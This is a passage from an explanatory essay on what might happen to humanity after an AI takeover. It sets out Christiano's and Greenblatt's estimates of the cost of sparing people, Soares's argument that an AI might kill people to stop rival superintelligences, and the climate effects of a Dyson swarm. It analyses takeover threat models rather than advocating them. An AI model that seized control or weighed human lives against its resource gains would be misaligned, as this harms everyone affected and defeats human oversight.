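Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, had set out some of those reasons in reply to Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* Christiano guesses that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on animals, the environment and even honouring gods that few still believe in. Because the gain would be so small, even a slight preference for keeping people alive, or for getting rid of them, would be enough to decide what the AI did.

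Keeping the Earth livable would set the machines back mainly by delaying them. Christiano thinks the delay would be closer to a month than a year. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt says it would probably be less than a month, and he expects the machines to lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

These guesses fit the faster growth rates in earlier sections. If machines stopped at 3 percent of the land instead of covering all of it, they would forgo about five doublings. Those would take 11 weeks at 16 days per doubling, but five years at one doubling a year. The delay would be shorter if the machines kept growing in space.

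#### What slight concern might not buy

Greenblatt compares several ways an AI could spare people. Preserving the Earth takes the most resources, keeping people alive in a shelter takes fewer, and keeping them only as digital copies might take as little as a trillionth of all resources. An AI that cared very slightly about people might therefore save their lives but still boil the oceans.

He also describes cases in which slight concern would not save people at all:

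- An impatient AI might consider even a month's delay too expensive.
- Several AI systems might be racing one another, so that any system that stopped to protect people would fall behind.
- An AI might never get around to such a tiny priority, just as people and organisations neglect cheap things that they would like to do.

A race is the most worrying case because it could arise from the same rivalry that Binder describes between countries. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason people would die after a takeover. He also thinks rapid industrial growth ruining the climate is a more plausible and much more important danger than a swarm of collectors around the Sun.

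Greenblatt roughly estimates the risks, assuming that AI has already seized power from people. He thinks there is an 85 percent chance that it would have at least a slight motive to keep them alive, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. After some adjustments, he estimates a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity and a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. When he adds deaths from the takeover itself and from AI that actively wants to harm people, the chance of extinction rises to 25 percent, and he expects about half of all people to die on average.

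The 85 percent chance of slight concern is the most important input, and it is a personal judgement. One reader of the notes accepted the reasoning but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. With that figure, the same calculation makes death by industrial expansion the likely outcome.

Soares's own estimate would be low. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he writes that making an AI care about people a little, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as making it fully trustworthy. An AI that liked something about people might also prefer an improved imitation of them. He compares this to conservationists who protect a wilderness but change it to end the animals' suffering.

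Soares says an AI might also kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Shulman answered that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using less than a trillionth of its resources. That answer is convincing for an AI that already controls the solar system, but a weaker one might find it safer to kill people than to watch them.

#### Bargains and hedges

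An AI indifferent to people might still spare them if it expected to benefit. Christiano suggests that humans in some other possible world, who kept control of their own AI, could run simulations of AI systems that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity. They could then reward the systems that behave kindly. An AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind. Others suggest that an AI might meet powerful aliens, who would judge its reliability by how it had treated its makers.

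These ideas sound far-fetched, but leaving people their sunlight would take so little of an AI's resources that a one-in-a-billion chance of their being right might be reason enough to do it. However, an observer might just as easily reward something else, such as fast growth, and the AI would have to weigh that possibility too. Soares accepts that an AI might save records of human brains to sell to aliens, but he counts that as a form of death. Nobody can test any of these ideas, so people can hope they are right but can't rely on them much.

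### What would a Dyson swarm do to the Earth?

A *Dyson swarm* is a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun and capturing much of its light. The collectors would turn the light into electricity and eventually into heat, which they would have to radiate away as infrared. If they surrounded the Sun evenly and radiated in all directions, the Earth would receive as much energy as it does now, but as infrared. Plants can't live on infrared, so harvests would fail whatever happened to the temperature.

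Yudkowsky and Soares warn that the infrared would cook the Earth unless the machines aimed it elsewhere. The Earth reflects very little infrared, so it would absorb up to 340 watts per square metre instead of 240, enough in principle to start a runaway greenhouse effect. But this warming is less certain than the loss of sunlight, because the upper air would absorb much of the infrared and could radiate it back to space before it warmed the ground. Without a greenhouse effect, a planet that absorbed 340 watts per square metre would settle at about 5 °C, 10 °C colder than the Earth is today.

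If the machines sent their heat elsewhere, the planet would freeze. By the rule used earlier for waste heat, losing 3 percent of its sunlight would cool the Earth by about 5 °C, nearly the difference between today's climate and the last ice age.

The position of the collectors could matter more than their number. A solid band of them at Mercury's distance from the Sun, lying exactly in the plane of the Earth's orbit, would have to be about 860,000 kilometres tall to hide the Sun from the Earth all year, yet it would catch only 0.7 percent of the Sun's light. Mercury's orbit is tilted by 7 degrees, and the same band along that orbit would cover the Sun for only about two weeks at a time, twice a year. Machines that gave even slight weight to people's sunlight could therefore avoid the worst positions with almost no loss of energy.

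#### Could they leave a gap?

Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion, or one part in 2.2 billion, covers only the light that strikes the Earth. A gap in the swarm would have to let out much more, because the Sun is a wide disc rather than a point. If the swarm were at Mercury's distance, the gap would need a radius of about 430,000 kilometres for people to see the whole disc. One part in 73,000 of the Sun's light would escape through it, 30,000 times the amount that reaches the Earth. Collectors farther out could catch most of the light that missed the Earth.

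The gap would also have to follow the Earth. A collector at Mercury's distance circles the Sun in 88 days, so it would keep overtaking the Earth and crossing the gap. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a moving gap is physically possible but expect it to take effort. Each collector could, for example, turn edge-on while it crossed, so that it blocked almost no light.

| What the machines would give up | Share of what they could use |
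|---|---|
| All crops and pasture, while they can build only on land | 32 percent of the land |
| A gap at Mercury's distance, with no collectors farther out | 1 part in 73,000 of the Sun's light |
| Only the light that strikes the Earth | 1 part in 2.2 billion |
| Electricity for indoor farms to feed everyone | 1 part in 3.8 trillion |
| The energy in people's food | 1 part in 480 trillion |

Once the machines can leave the planet, they would give up far less by sparing people. An AI that cared only slightly about people would therefore be far more dangerous in its first years on Earth than later, when it could spare them and lose almost nothing.

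### Where would the material come from?

A full swarm would need far more material than the Earth's mines could supply. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute propose taking apart Mercury. The planet is close to the Sun, rich in metal and small enough for machines to throw its rock into space without enormous effort. They make the following assumptions:

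- The work starts with one square kilometre of collectors on Mercury.
- The collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable power.
- A tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet.
- Half of the material is suitable for new collectors.
- Five years pass between digging up the rock and switching on the collectors made from it.

On these assumptions, the machines would dismantle Mercury in 31 years. Half of its mass, spread over a sphere at its distance from the Sun, comes to about 4 kilograms per square metre. Sunlight there is almost seven times as strong as at the Earth, so a collector of that weight would take about three days to collect as much energy as was used to make it. The five-year wait therefore limits how fast the collecting area grows. Each round of building would still multiply that area several hundred times, an average of one doubling about every seven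 months.

Such growth would give people on Earth little warning, because five years before the swarm was complete, it would still catch less than 1 percent of the Sun's light. A complete swarm of thinner collectors, weighing 100 grams per square metre like the plastic solar film, would use little more than 1 percent of Mercury's mass.

The plan calculates energy and mass but doesn't include a design for the machines. Like the 1980 proposal for a lunar factory, it assumes that a seed can make everything it needs, including computers, from local rock. Mercury also has little carbon or water for making the plastics and chemicals that factories on Earth use.

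#### Would the machines leave the Earth alone?

Space offers machines far more energy and room to shed heat than Earth does. Sunlight there is constant, and there is no rain or dust to damage solar panels.

Machines would not need to use up the Earth to reach space. Launching 100,000 tonnes of equipment, at the half a gigajoule per kilogram assumed earlier, would take about as much energy as people now use in 45 minutes. Going on to Mercury would take more, but still very little compared with what an automated economy could produce.

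But Soares notes that an indifferent AI could harvest both the Sun and the living world. It would have a reason to build another factory on Earth as long as that factory recovered the resources used to build it sooner than one in space. This would almost certainly be true in the early years, because the mines, chip plants and power stations are all on Earth.

### Data centres in orbit

Companies are planning to move some of their computing into space. In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission approved SpaceX's plan for up to a million data-centre satellites. Neenan's *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that the company must have the first in orbit by November 2033 and complete the constellation by November 2040. Google and Blue Origin have projects of their own, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Clears SpaceX to Launch One Million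 Orbital Data Centre Satellites* (2026).

*FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) describes the plan as a way around the physical and regulatory limits on ground-based data centres. If so, some of this industry may move into orbit because of the votes in Ohio and elsewhere, much as Binder expects factories to move to the next state if one state bans them.

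The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit 500 to 1,002 kilometres above the ground. Even if each were a square 75 metres across that always faced the Sun, a million of them would generate less than 2 terawatts and block less than 0.005 percent of the Earth's sunlight. SpaceX would have to build each one on the ground and launch it by rocket, so its factories and launch sites would limit how fast the constellation could grow.
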